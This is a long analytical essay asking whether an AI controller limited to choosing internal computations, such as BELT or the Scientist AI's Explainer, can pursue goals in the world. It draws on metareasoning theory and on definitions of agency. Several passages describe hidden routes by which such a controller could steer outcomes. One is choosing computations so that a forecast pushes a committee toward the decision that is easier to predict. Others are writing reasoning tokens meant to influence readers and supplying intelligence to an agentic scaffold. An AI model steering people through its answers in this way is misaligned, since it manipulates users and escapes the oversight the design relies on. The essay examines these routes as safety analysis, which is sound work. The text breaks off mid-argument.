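# Whether an AI controller limited to internal computations can pursue goals in the world

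## Controllers that choose what a system computes

Many AI systems can vary how much computation they do on a question. A chess program can examine more positions before it moves, a planner can run more simulations, and a language model can write more reasoning before it answers. For a long time, a fixed rule, such as a depth limit or a clock, usually determined how much of this work a system did and in what order. Newer systems often use a controller, a learned component that selects which computations the system performs and when it stops.

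A controller of this kind makes choices that take effect inside the computer. It sends no messages, moves no machinery and spends no money. According to one argument in AI safety, such a component cannot pursue goals in the world, however capable it becomes, because none of its actions reach the world. The argument matters in practice because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues are developing the Scientist AI, a design whose central component is much like this.

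### Why systems ration computation

For most problems of interest, the full calculation is infeasible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of wet grass. It is easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains, but much harder to estimate how likely rain is if the grass is wet, because that depends on every other way the grass could have got wet, including snow, sleet, a sprinkler left on, and all the combinations of these. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unstated facts, so a system can't sum over all of them in any useful time and has to pick a few.

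Choosing computations well can greatly reduce how many are needed. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) give the example of the chess match that IBM's Deep Blue won against Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov, by their figures, played at almost the same level evaluating only three a second.

Extra computation can also do harm. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* that language models built to reason at length often continue reasoning after reaching a correct answer. This wastes computation, and the models sometimes replace the correct answer with a wrong one.

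### Metareasoning as a decision problem

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning steps are worth the computing time they take. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the decision-theoretic version to 1968, when J. E. Matheson borrowed it from the theory of information value. Just as a firm can work out what a market survey is worth before paying for it, a program can estimate what a calculation is worth before running it. I. J. Good independently proposed the idea the same year as a way to control search in chess. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald extended it to whole sequences of computations and used it to guide a program that played Othello.

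Hay and colleagues write the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choice over time. Its ingredients are these:

- The state is the record of the computations so far and their results, which fixes what the system currently believes.
- The actions are the computations still available, plus "stop".
- Each computation costs a fixed amount *c* and earns nothing.
- Stopping pays the expected value of the best answer or decision, judged by the system's beliefs at that moment.

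A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its expected total reward is the expected value of the final decision minus *c* times the expected number of computations. Callaway and colleagues use the same structure, and their running example is an emergency manager who must choose which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She has time to run only some of the simulations that would estimate the damage to each city. The simulations have, in their words, "no external effects", so the tornado takes the same path whichever ones she runs.

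The value of a computation is the expected gain in the quality of the final answer or decision from one more computation, minus its cost. Suppose a system must answer a yes-or-no question, where a right answer pays 1 and a wrong one pays nothing. It currently gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. If it stops now it answers yes and can expect 0.7. One computation is available, at a cost of 0.02. With chance 2/3 the result will raise the probability of "yes" to 0.95, and with chance 1/3 it will lower it to 0.2. (These average out to 0.7, as they must. A system that expected its belief to rise on average should have raised it already.)

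After the favourable result, the system answers yes and is right with probability 0.95. After the unfavourable one, it switches to no and is right with probability 0.8. Its expected accuracy is therefore 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.9, which is 0.2 higher than if it stopped at once. Subtracting the 0.02 penalty for running the computation leaves a net gain of 0.18. The system should therefore run the computation, as it should with any penalty below 0.2.

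The whole gain comes from the chance that the computation changes the system's answer. If the two results were instead 0.8 and 0.6, equally likely, the system would answer yes either way. Its accuracy would stay at 0.7 and the computation would be worth −0.02, even though it would be informative. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that a controller that always chooses the most informative computation may obtain an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. Information and value coincide in one important case, when the final output is itself a probability and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever turned out true. The value of a single computation, before its cost, then equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

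Looking only one step ahead can make a system stop computing too early. Suppose the system again starts at 0.7, and the first computation leads to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chance. Expected accuracy afterwards is still 0.7, so a one-step calculation values the computation at −0.02 and the system stops. But suppose that at 0.5 a second computation is available with the same penalty, leading to 0.9 or 0.1. A system that runs the first computation, and runs the second only if the first leads to 0.5, reaches an accuracy of 0.9 with an average penalty of 0.03. It nets 0.87, while the one-step system nets 0.7. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever a one-step policy computes, the best policy does too. The one-step policy therefore never computes for too long, but it often stops too early.

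Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy's expected number of computations cannot exceed the gain from perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. In the example, perfect information would raise accuracy from 0.7 to 1, so with a penalty of 0.02 the limit is 15. This limit applies only to the average. They construct a case in which the evidence keeps returning to an even balance, and there the best policy has a small but nonzero chance of exceeding any given number of computations.

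Exact solutions are rarely practical because, according to Tuisov, finding the best way to allocate computation is generally as hard as the original search problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), which already describes computations as "internal actions", makes a similar point about planning but adds that some metareasoning can still be better than none. Controllers therefore usually have to approximate the best allocation, and one way to get a good approximation is to learn it.

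### Controllers that learn

Callaway and colleagues gave an early general method. Their controller scores each candidate computation with a weighted sum of four quantities: the value of the computation if it were the last one, the value of complete knowledge, the value of complete knowledge of the relevant facts, and the penalty for computing. Training finds good weights by trial. One of their tests closely resembles the 0.7 example. The system had to predict one of two outcomes, scoring +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and could first gather up to 29 noisy pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. The learned controller came within about 5% of the best possible score at every penalty tested, and beat the one-step policy by 20% on average.

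A second line of work concerned which simulations to run. Programs that play Go often choose a move by playing out many random continuations, and the controller picks where the next one starts. The dominant method, a 2006 algorithm called UCT, took its selection rule from the mathematics of slot machines. Hay and colleagues objected that the analogy fails. Every pull on a slot machine wins or loses real money, so a player has reason to avoid machines that look bad, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Slot-machine rules also don't address when to stop, which is half of the controller's job. The selection rules that Hay and colleagues derived by hand outperformed the slot-machine rules in both Go and simpler choices.

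With language models the problem has become commercial, since each extra word of reasoning costs money. BELT, a system that Ni and colleagues published in October 2026, is an especially pure example of a controller. The language model stays frozen. A small separate network reads the model's hidden states, the numbers that pass through it as it works, and at intervals chooses whether the model should stop and answer or continue. The objective to maximise is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model has produced. At a penalty of 0.00001 per token, one of the settings they used, a thousand tokens lower the score as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy.

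Training proceeds in two stages. In the first, the network learns to predict four things from recorded attempts at mathematics problems:

- whether the answer the model would give now is correct;
- whether the answer it would give at the natural end of its reasoning is correct;
- whether a correct answer will be available at any later point;
- whether the present answer matches the final one.

In the second stage, a linear rule fitted to the same kind of records turns these predictions (or the features behind them) into a choice to stop or continue. The predictions do not depend on the price of tokens, so a new price requires only a new linear rule. On five mathematics benchmarks unlike the training data, BELT cut token use by 41% for one model and 51% for another, with no loss of accuracy on average. It also carried over to programming tasks and text-based games, although it was trained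 only on mathematics.

The four predictions distinguish situations that a plain confidence score would not. A model should continue if it is probably wrong now but likely to find the right answer later, and stop if it is probably right now but likely to change its answer. The textbook theory excludes the second case. Tuisov proves that a computation never has negative value before its cost is subtracted, because the system can always ignore the result and give the answer it would have given anyway. A language model partway through a long argument does not reliably do this, so a stopping controller may protect accuracy as well as save money.

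Other recent systems choose among many kinds of work. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides how to use its computing budget and selects tasks for workers to carry out. Across four benchmarks and three frontier models, it beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, and it often kept improving at budgets where direct control levelled off. It also used the results of earlier tasks to build later ones. This controller decides much more than whether to stop or continue.

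In most reasoning models there is no separate controller at all. The network that does the reasoning also sets its length, simply by ending it. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, has taught such models to spend more effort on hard problems, and developers add length limits or difficulty-based budgets to keep the effort in check. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, review these methods and note that nearly all of them deal with one problem at a time. They also mention a newer method, ROI-Reasoning, that trains models to solve or skip questions under a shared cap. (Chat products that send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model ration computation too, by choosing between networks.)

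Fan and colleagues tested how seven models divide a single token budget among the questions in an exam. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with visible point values. A good metareasoner would weigh each question's points against the tokens it would probably need. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. Later questions received less effort, especially in longer exams. The correlation between position and effort was −0.17 with five questions and −0.48 with twenty, while the correlation between point value and effort stayed between 0 and 0.11. The five models that the team ran locally did serious work on about 80% of the questions in the short exams and 40% in the long ones. Instructions to plan ahead spread the effort more evenly but did not direct it towards the valuable questions.

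All seven models came from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, so the result may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026. It does show that a model can reason well about a problem and still allocate its effort badly. Controlling computation well seems to require separate training, so it matters what that training rewards.

### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is an attempt to build a highly capable system that explains and predicts but has no goals. LawZero, which is developing it, has published the design in stages. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, and three parts of it matter here.

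The first is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a context and a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. The data distinguish facts from claims. A sentence from a website is normally entered as something the source said, and the Predictor has to infer whether it is true. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its deployed answers, a property the designers call consequence invariance.

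The Predictor can answer a query in a single pass or after deliberation. In deliberation, a second learned component, the Explainer, generates a small set of further statements relevant to the query, without marking them true or false. The Predictor assigns truth values to these statements, uses them to compute an answer to the original query, and averages the answers over several such rounds.

In the wet grass example, the query is whether it rained, given that the grass is wet. The Explainer proposes "the sprinkler was on", and the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.5 (all numbers here are invented). The Predictor puts the chance of rain at 0.2 if the sprinkler was on and 0.9 if it was off, so the overall chance of rain is the average, 0.55. For a mathematical conjecture, the proposed statements might form a sketch of a proof, and a good sketch can justify far more confidence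 than a first impression.

In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from March 2026, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call the Predictor the estimator. They also describe a generator, similar to the later Explainer, that "directs attention to relevant features of the world". They allow the generator much more freedom than the estimator because the estimator checks what the generator produces.

The third part is the scaffold, ordinary program code that calls the Predictor and any other tools and determines what the system outputs. Before releasing a probability, the scaffold can use the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withhold the answer if the increase is too large. The designers want any action the system takes in the world to come from the scaffold, whose code people can read and audit. They accept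 that a scaffold may make the complete system an agent even when the Predictor is not one.

The Explainer is the part that resembles a controller of computation. Its choice of statements matters because the Predictor is an approximation and there is time for only a few, which is the situation metareasoning was meant for. If the Predictor were perfect, the choice would hardly matter, because averaging over the answers to any intermediate question would give the same probability. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest training the Explainer's deliberation to find short explanations that reduce the prediction's uncertainty. In metareasoning terms, brevity saves computation and reduced uncertainty is the gain. For a system that outputs probabilities, this is close to Tuisov's result about logarithmic scoring.

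Tuisov's result concerns the reduction in uncertainty to expect before seeing what a computation returns, which is close to, but not the same as, the reduction that actually occurs. A training signal based on the actual reduction could favour statements that leave the Predictor confident over statements that leave it correct. The suggestion in the 2025 paper is too brief to tell which reduction is meant.

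The Explainer also has far more options than BELT, which has only two actions. It writes sentences, so it can choose anything its language can express. When a query concerns somebody's claim, though, the statements considered must include whether that claim is true. The Explainer also runs during training, where its proposals influence which unobserved facts the Predictor learns about. Its choices can therefore have lasting effects on the Predictor, whereas a stopping rule attached to a frozen model cannot change that model.

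The Explainer might also learn differently. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises reward, so if one explanation scores 3 and another scores 1, a fully trained maximiser produces the first every time. The 2025 paper proposes a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each option in proportion to its reward. It would produce the first explanation three times in four and the second once in four. Bengio and colleagues prefer this because a maximiser can become overconfident by settling on one good explanation and ignoring equally good rivals, which a GFlowNet would continue to sample.

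The difference between a GFlowNet and a maximiser is one of degree. The same paper notes that adjusting a setting called temperature can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimiser. Raising the scores to the fourth power before sampling turns the odds of 3 to 1 into 81 to 1, and the sampler then behaves almost like the maximiser. It is also uncertain whether the finished design will use a GFlowNet for this job. The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues defines the Explainer by its function, without specifying a training objective for it. The closest guidance is a remark that the success of a related component, which learns to select calls to outside tools, should be measured by improvement in the Predictor's training objective and not by downstream effects.

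### The question

Metareasoning theory isolates computations from the world by definition. Callaway and colleagues assume that computations have no external effects, and Tuisov explicitly excludes cases in which an intermediate step changes the external world. A controller that steers the world therefore cannot arise within the theory. Actual controllers, however, run on physical machines, take time that someone pays for, and help shape answers that people read and act on. Their training may also draw, directly or indirectly, on what happened after those answers went out. This raises the question of whether a controller that chooses only computations could still come to favour some outcomes in the world over others, and select computations to bring them about.

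## What counts as an internal action, and what counts as pursuing a goal in the world

Some definitions of "internal action" and "pursuing a goal" make it trivially true that a controller limited to selecting computations cannot pursue goals in the world. Under other definitions, the claim needs evidence. An action may count as internal because of where it happens, what it is for or what it can affect. "Pursuing a goal" can describe a person, a mouse looking for cheese and, at a stretch, a thermostat.

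### Three tests for an internal action

An action is internal under the location test if it happens inside the machine, under the purpose test if its intended effect is a change in the system's own computation, and under the reach test if it can affect things outside the machine only through the system's output. In simple cases, the three tests give the same result. For example, when BELT, the small network that controls whether a frozen language model stops or continues, selects "continue", the selection happens on a chip, is meant to improve the answer, and appears to change only what the model writes next.

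Philosophers have had similar trouble with human thought. In *Mental Action*, Antonia Peacocke surveys several ways of distinguishing mental actions. Some philosophers contrast them with bodily actions, others say they are covert, and Joëlle Proust defines them as things people do to produce representations in themselves. These proposals correspond roughly to location, reach and purpose. Peacocke thinks each fits some mental actions but risks excluding others, so she gives examples instead of defining "mental", such as adding 67 and 78, recalling a birthday party or making a contingency plan.

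Peacocke distinguishes mental action from mental activity. A mental action is something the whole person does, by acting on an intention and guiding what happens to fit it. Mental activity includes processes that the person does not control and may be unaware of, such as the visual system binding separate features into the appearance of a single object. By this standard, most of what goes on in a neural network is activity, and only choices such as BELT's "continue" are candidates for action. Even those are doubtful candidates, because a controller is one part of a system rather than the whole.

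An action is also intentional only under some descriptions. Peacocke retells Donald Davidson's example of someone who turns on the lights at home and thereby alerts a prowler. If the person didn't know the prowler was there, this single act was intentional as turning on the lights but not as alerting the prowler. Under the purpose test, then, the same computation can be internal when selected for one purpose and external when selected for another. For example, a controller that rechecks some arithmetic also delays the answer by a second. The delay is a side effect if the controller selects the recheck to catch errors, but if it selects the recheck to cause the delay, the same operation is a way of acting on whoever is waiting.

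Philosophers also disagree about how much of thinking is something people actively do. Galen Strawson argued in 2003 that the most a person does is set the mind to a topic and wait for content to come, a view he called "mental ballistics". Thomas Metzinger, drawing on empirical research, has argued that two-thirds of conscious mental life is not active. Strawson's account is contested as a description of people, but it fits many AI controllers well. BELT sets the language model running again, and the model produces the next piece of reasoning. In the Scientist AI, the Explainer proposes a statement and the Predictor supplies its probability.

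Such a controller can choose which questions to investigate but not what the answers are. This limits its control over the conclusions, but only loosely, because a conclusion can depend heavily on where one looks and when one stops, as when a researcher stops after finding a welcome result.

### Four hard cases

The three tests come apart on actions that real systems take.

| Action | Happens inside the machine? | Aimed at the system's own computation? | Affects nothing outside except through the output? |
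|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a reasoning token that a user later sees | Yes | Yes | Depends on what counts as output |
| Calling a search tool | No | Yes | No |
| Writing to a memory that persists between queries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running a computation that heats the chip | Yes | Yes | No |

**A reasoning token.** When the Explainer writes "the sprinkler was on", the sentence is a step in a calculation. According to the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the system can also show the user such statements along with the probability, to explain how it got there. If only the probability counts as output, the sentence has reached a person by a second route and fails the reach test. If the explanation also counts as output, the sentence passes, but the test is much weaker, since an explanation in ordinary language can carry far more information than one number.

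A search call passes the purpose test because the system makes it to learn something. But the request leaves the machine, and another company's server receives it and may record it. Fornasiere and colleagues accordingly list querying databases among the things a language model with internet access can do to the world, along with sending emails and executing code. If the developers put a copy of the same database on a local disk, the call would become internal by the location test, although its purpose would be the same.

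A memory write, in which the system saves a note for later, passes all three tests. It happens on the system's own hardware, changes only the system's own later computation, and reaches people only through later answers. Yet Bengio and colleagues rule it out in their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, where they argue that having a goal requires a persistent state that keeps track of which outcome to favour. The three tests allow memory writes because none of them mentions time. A usable definition has to limit an internal action to the system's computation *on the present query*, and under that limit a memory write fails the purpose test.

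**A computation that heats the chip.** Every computation takes time, draws power and gives off heat, so if the reach test is strict, nothing passes it. Intention offers a way to set the heat aside. In the formal account given in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent that does not believe it can influence an outcome therefore does not cause it intentionally. A controller with no representation of temperature can run a chip as hot as it likes without heating it on purpose. The exemption lasts only as long as the controller's ignorance, however, and a more capable controller may represent more of the machine it runs on. (Whether heat and timing give it a usable route to the outside is a separate matter.)

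### A reasoner that is part of its world

Heat is one instance of a general problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents through two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain because it isn't in the game. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than the world she has to model, she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it, and no fixed list of inputs and outputs separates her from it.

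Most theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known idealised agent, interacts with its environment only by sending actions and receiving observations and rewards. The theory of metareasoning similarly treats computations as actions in a separate decision problem. Any real controller is in Emmy's position. Its computations are physical events in the same world that its answers describe, and an engineer chose the boundary between "inside" and "outside" for convenience.

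The two characters also differ in what they can improve. Alexei optimises the game and may gather information to work out which game he is playing, but he does not change how he thinks. A pure controller of computation optimises the thinking and has no moves in the game. For Emmy, the two jobs overlap because her brain is part of her world, so a change to her thinking is also a small change to the world.

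Because a controller is embedded in the world, nobody can infer from the physics alone that its computations have no outside effects. But embeddedness does not show that the controller will steer anything, since a falling rock is embedded too. The remaining question is whether the controller selects computations for the sake of their outside effects, and answering it requires an account of goals.

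### The three pillars of agency

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues divides agency into three "pillars". Affordances are the range of actions a system can take to change the world. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and act accordingly. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Each is a matter of degree. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they have in mind, so removing any one would prevent most of the ways people could lose control of it. Their proposed Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence but have no goals and very few affordances. Restricting two pillars provides a margin of safety in case one restriction fails.

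As an example of an entity with no affordances, they give a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. The example also shows how hard it is to have no affordances at all, because many people with the syndrome can still blink or move their eyes, which is enough to hold a conversation by picking out letters of the alphabet for a patient listener.

Fornasiere and colleagues use the term "affordances" for both external and internal actions. They introduce affordances as the scope of actions available to a system, such as moving chess pieces and sending emails. Later they write that the estimator (the Predictor) lacks many affordances needed for scientific inquiry, such as generating hypotheses and coming up with insightful questions, and that the generator supplies them. If internal actions count, a controller of computation can have enormous affordances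 even though it may have almost no direct effects on the world. An argument that starts from the premise that the controller has few affordances therefore has to use the term only for direct effects on the world throughout.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) define a goal-directed system as one that breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with the usual logarithmic penalty does not qualify, because its best strategy is to report the probability that the evidence supports. Bengio and colleagues say a classifier does have a preference if its training gives one category double weight.

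Suppose the evidence given to a classifier implies a probability *p* that a patient has a disease, and the training penalty counts twice when the disease is present. The report that minimises the expected penalty is then 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where ordinary training would give *p*. When *p* is one half, the classifier reports two thirds. This shift reflects a preference for false alarms over missed cases, and nothing in the training favours a world with more disease. A controller's preference for short explanations over long ones is harmless in the same way. Only preferences about what happens outside the system bear on whether it pursues goals in the world.

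*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) also makes it necessary to separate internal actions from pursuing goals in the world. It describes agency as a profile of seven capacities, which are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Its definition of goal-directedness includes directing internal resources, such as energy and "cogitation", towards a goal. BELT shows several of these capacities. It represents the state of the reasoning, predicts how each choice will turn out and uses computation to raise a score. It is therefore goal-directed in Chai and Railton's sense, and its goal is to reach correct answers with little computation. They say that people do not usually consider systems that only classify or predict, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, to be agents, because such systems take no other actions.

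### Measuring agency in bits

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposed a way to measure agency. He describes an agent as something that achieves its goals robustly, despite chance and even opponents, and he measures its agency by how improbable that success would be if it chose at random. He illustrates this with the game Go. Suppose that only one move in a hundred is good against a reasonable opponent, and that a game takes about a hundred moves. Random play then finds a winning line with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability gives the score in bits, which is about 6.6 per move and 664 for the whole game. The laws of physics score zero because they favour no outcome.

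The number depends heavily on the opponent. A random player beats another random player about half the time, so winning against one demonstrates only about one bit. This dependence is reasonable, because beating a strong opponent takes more skill, but it means that a system's score in one setting cannot simply be carried over to another.

A more serious difficulty is that improbable success need not involve a goal in the world. Random digits would match the 200-digit product of two large numbers with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰, so a program that multiplies them correctly scores the same 664 bits as the Go player, yet nobody would call it a powerful agent. The measure can indicate agency only if it is restricted to outcomes outside the system. Bengio clearly intends this restriction, since he wants predictors that are extremely accurate but not agents. A controller that finds a long and unlikely proof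 has done a great deal of selection, but the number of bits doesn't show what that selection was aimed at.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, measure empowerment in bits. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that a system's choice of action can carry about what it observes next. Their test case is a small maze where the system can move left, right, or down to a cue. Cheese lies on one side and an electric shock on the other. Both arrangements are equally likely, and the cue reveals which one is in place. Going left or right traps the system, so every further move leads to the same observation.

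At the start, left and right look alike to the agent because each offers an even chance of cheese or a shock. It therefore has two distinguishable options, the cue or a side, and its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If it goes straight to a side, its later moves make no difference, so its empowerment falls to 0. If it visits the cue first, all three moves lead to different and predictable observations, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

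Visiting the cue resembles an internal action because it brings no cheese and its value comes from what the agent learns. Yet it increases the agent's control over what happens next. A computation can also increase the control of the system that runs it, so a controller with no direct effects on the outside world may still add to the power of a larger system that has such effects.

Empowerment is a poor measure of goals. Wilson and colleagues distinguish potential empowerment, which covers everything the agent could do, from actual empowerment, which takes its preferences into account. An agent that reliably prefers cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. Because it would never do anything else, its actual empowerment is zero, even though it is the only agent in the maze with an obvious goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also notes that the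 classic measure ignores whether anyone attains a goal and any limits on their reasoning.

The score also depends on what counts as an observation. Wilson and colleagues had to simplify a standard version of the maze, which had 24 possible observations, because every action in it already led to different observations, so empowerment started at its maximum. Likewise, a controller may have a great deal of empowerment if its own later internal states count as observations, but very little if only events outside the machine count.

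### Acting differently when the effects change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a goal from a lucky result by defining an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit is an agent, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

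Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse chooses left or right, but the ground is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the probability that the cheese is on the right is changed to 0.1, these chances swap. A mouse that is pursuing cheese switches to the left once it has learned of the change, while a mouse that runs right out of habit keeps running right. Both mice behaved identically before the change, so the experiment is needed to tell them apart.

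Kenton and colleagues accept the odd conclusion that a thermostat is not an agent, but the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. The same holds for most reinforcement learning systems. Once training has ended, the frozen policy usually does not adapt, but the training process would have produced another policy in another environment. On this view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

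By this test, BELT and its training process count as an agent with respect to accuracy and compute use. If the language model became more likely to spoil a correct answer by reasoning for longer, new training records would reflect this, and retraining would produce a controller that stops earlier. But BELT and its training process don't count as an agent with respect to anything the readers of the answers do. If those readers started using the answers for something quite different, the recorded mathematics problems and the training would stay the same, so the controller would too.

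The verdict is less certain for a more capable controller, because its behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. A capable language model that reads in its instructions that the heater now cools the room can change the heater's settings at once, without retraining. A controller that reads the query and its context, as the Explainer does, could in principle adapt in the same way to what the text reveals about how people will use the answer. The experiment on such a system therefore has to vary what it reads as well as its training.

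The definition also depends on what the analyst puts in the diagram. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the diagram leaves out the thing a system is really optimising, the method will label some earlier step as the goal. An analyst who draws only a controller, its computations and its accuracy score will find that accuracy is the goal, because the diagram allows no other result. The analyst has to include the outside world in the diagram to find out whether the controller pursues anything there.

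### A classifier that becomes a player

In online discussion of the 2025 paper, a critic objected to the contrast between systems that act and systems that answer. Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as goal-directed, but not an ordinary classifier. But someone could train a classifier to grade chess moves, then add a few lines of code that play the move with the highest grade. The classifier would then be a chess player, though the network would be the same and only the name for its outputs would have changed. Similarly, one can describe a language model that runs a company as merely predicting the next word. We therefore learn very little about a system from the fact that some description makes it look passive.

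The usual reply is that agency belongs to the whole system. The classifier grades moves, the extra code picks one, and the combination plays chess. The Scientist AI's designers take this position when they leave any agency to the scaffold. Peacocke's account of action supports this view, since she holds that the whole agent performs an action, not a part of it.

The reply is right, but it concedes a good deal, because learning that the grading network is only a part won't reassure anyone worried about chess-playing systems. The causal definition still distinguishes one grading network from another. Suppose someone rewires the program to play the move with the *lowest* grade. If the network learned from a fixed library of positions graded by experts, retraining it would produce the same grades, and the program would lose every game. If it learned from games the program itself played, with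 a reward for winning, retraining would teach it to give bad moves high grades and good moves low ones, until the program won again. The two networks might have output identical grades before the change, but only the second network's grades served to bring about wins.

The critic is right that an output's label doesn't settle the question. The answer depends on whether the process that shaped the outputs would have responded to their effects. A participant in the same discussion defended question-answering systems on similar grounds, arguing that their answers follow from a standard, roughly truth, that doesn't depend on what people will do with the answers.

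The objection still has force against the complete system. The network that learned from the fixed library plays excellent chess when someone connects it in the obvious way, which is how people usually connect things. Kenton and colleagues analyse a closely related case, a common arrangement in reinforcement learning called actor-critic. One component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring and is scored on accuracy. The other, the actor, takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

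A system has a control incentive over something when its choices can influence that thing and doing so would raise its reward. If an analyst draws the critic as the only decision-maker in an actor-critic system, the diagram shows no control incentive over the state of the world or the reward. Kenton and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect because the actor and critic together do try to influence both. When they treat the two components as a single decision-maker, the incentive appears.

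A controller of computation needs checking at both levels for the same reason. It might have no control incentive and still supply the intelligence in a system that has one. Finding that the controller has no goals would show that the system will not steer the world because of the controller, but the system might still do so for other reasons.

### Optimising thought and optimising the world

The most important distinction is between a controller that improves the system's thinking and one that uses that thinking to change something outside the system. Wilson and colleagues borrow a related distinction that philosophers draw between beliefs and desires. If a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, but if a desire doesn't match the world, the world has to change.

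An accuracy score measures only how well an answer matches the fact, so a controller can raise it by changing either one. Suppose a system forecasts whether a committee will approve a new drug. Its controller can select the computations that bring the forecast closest to what the committee is going to do. If the members read the forecast, the controller could also select computations that produce a forecast likely to push them towards whichever decision is easier to predict. Both strategies raise the score using only internal actions, but the second does so by optimising the world rather than the system's thinking. Which strategy training encourages depends on whether the answers could affect the facts while the controller was learning.

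The line is harder to draw when the final output is a decision. The emergency manager in the tornado example values each simulation by how much it improves the evacuation. If a controller selected the simulations for her, its score would depend on how well the evacuation went, which is an outcome in the world. Any controller that thinks well on an agent's behalf serves that agent's goals. The Scientist AI's controller starts from a better position because its system outputs probabilities, which can be scored against a fixed set of data.

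The causal definition turns this into a workable criterion. A controller pursues a goal in the world if it, or the process that trained it, would select different computations were those computations to affect something outside the system differently, and if its selections consistently favour one outcome there. New facts about the world are another matter. A good controller *should* run different computations when the committee gets a new chairman, since the evidence has changed. The warning sign is a response to changes in the controller's own influence. (Forecasts that alter what they predict blur this line, because even an honest forecaster has to allow for its own effect.)

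Under the purpose test, an action is internal if the controller selects it for its effect on the computation and not for any effect outside. By the criterion above, a controller limited to such actions cannot pursue goals in the world, but this is true by definition, and an engineer cannot apply it to a particular controller without first finding out what that controller is optimising. An engineer can check the location test by inspecting the wiring, but an action can pass it and still influence people, as the reasoning token does. A strict reach test would rule out any influence, but no physical computation passes it. Arguing from the wiring to the absence of goals therefore requires further premises about what the controller's training rewards and how much its choices can change what leaves the machine.

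## The argument that internal actions limit agency, premise by premise

In its strongest form, the argument that a controller of computation cannot pursue goals in the world has four premises:

1. The controller only selects computations.
2. Those computations reach the world only through the system's intended output.
3. The question and the data fix that output, which leaves no freedom to steer.
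4. Training never rewards the controller for effects outside the system.

Therefore the controller cannot pursue goals in the world.

This list is a reconstruction, drawn mostly from separate remarks about a whole question-answering system in Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper on the Scientist AI. The list extends those remarks to a controller inside such a system, which causes some of the problems below.

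### The remarks behind the premises

Bengio and colleagues write that the Scientist AI's "actions" (their quotation marks) are "strictly limited to computing probabilistic answers", which they present as a limit on its affordances. This claim supplies premise 1, and also premise 2 if only the answers leave the machine.

Premise 3 comes from their claim that, given the starting assumptions and the data, each question has one correct probability. The system gets the best possible training score only by returning that probability. A perfectly trained system would have no alternative answers, so it could not choose one for its effect on events. They add that a real network only approximates this optimum.

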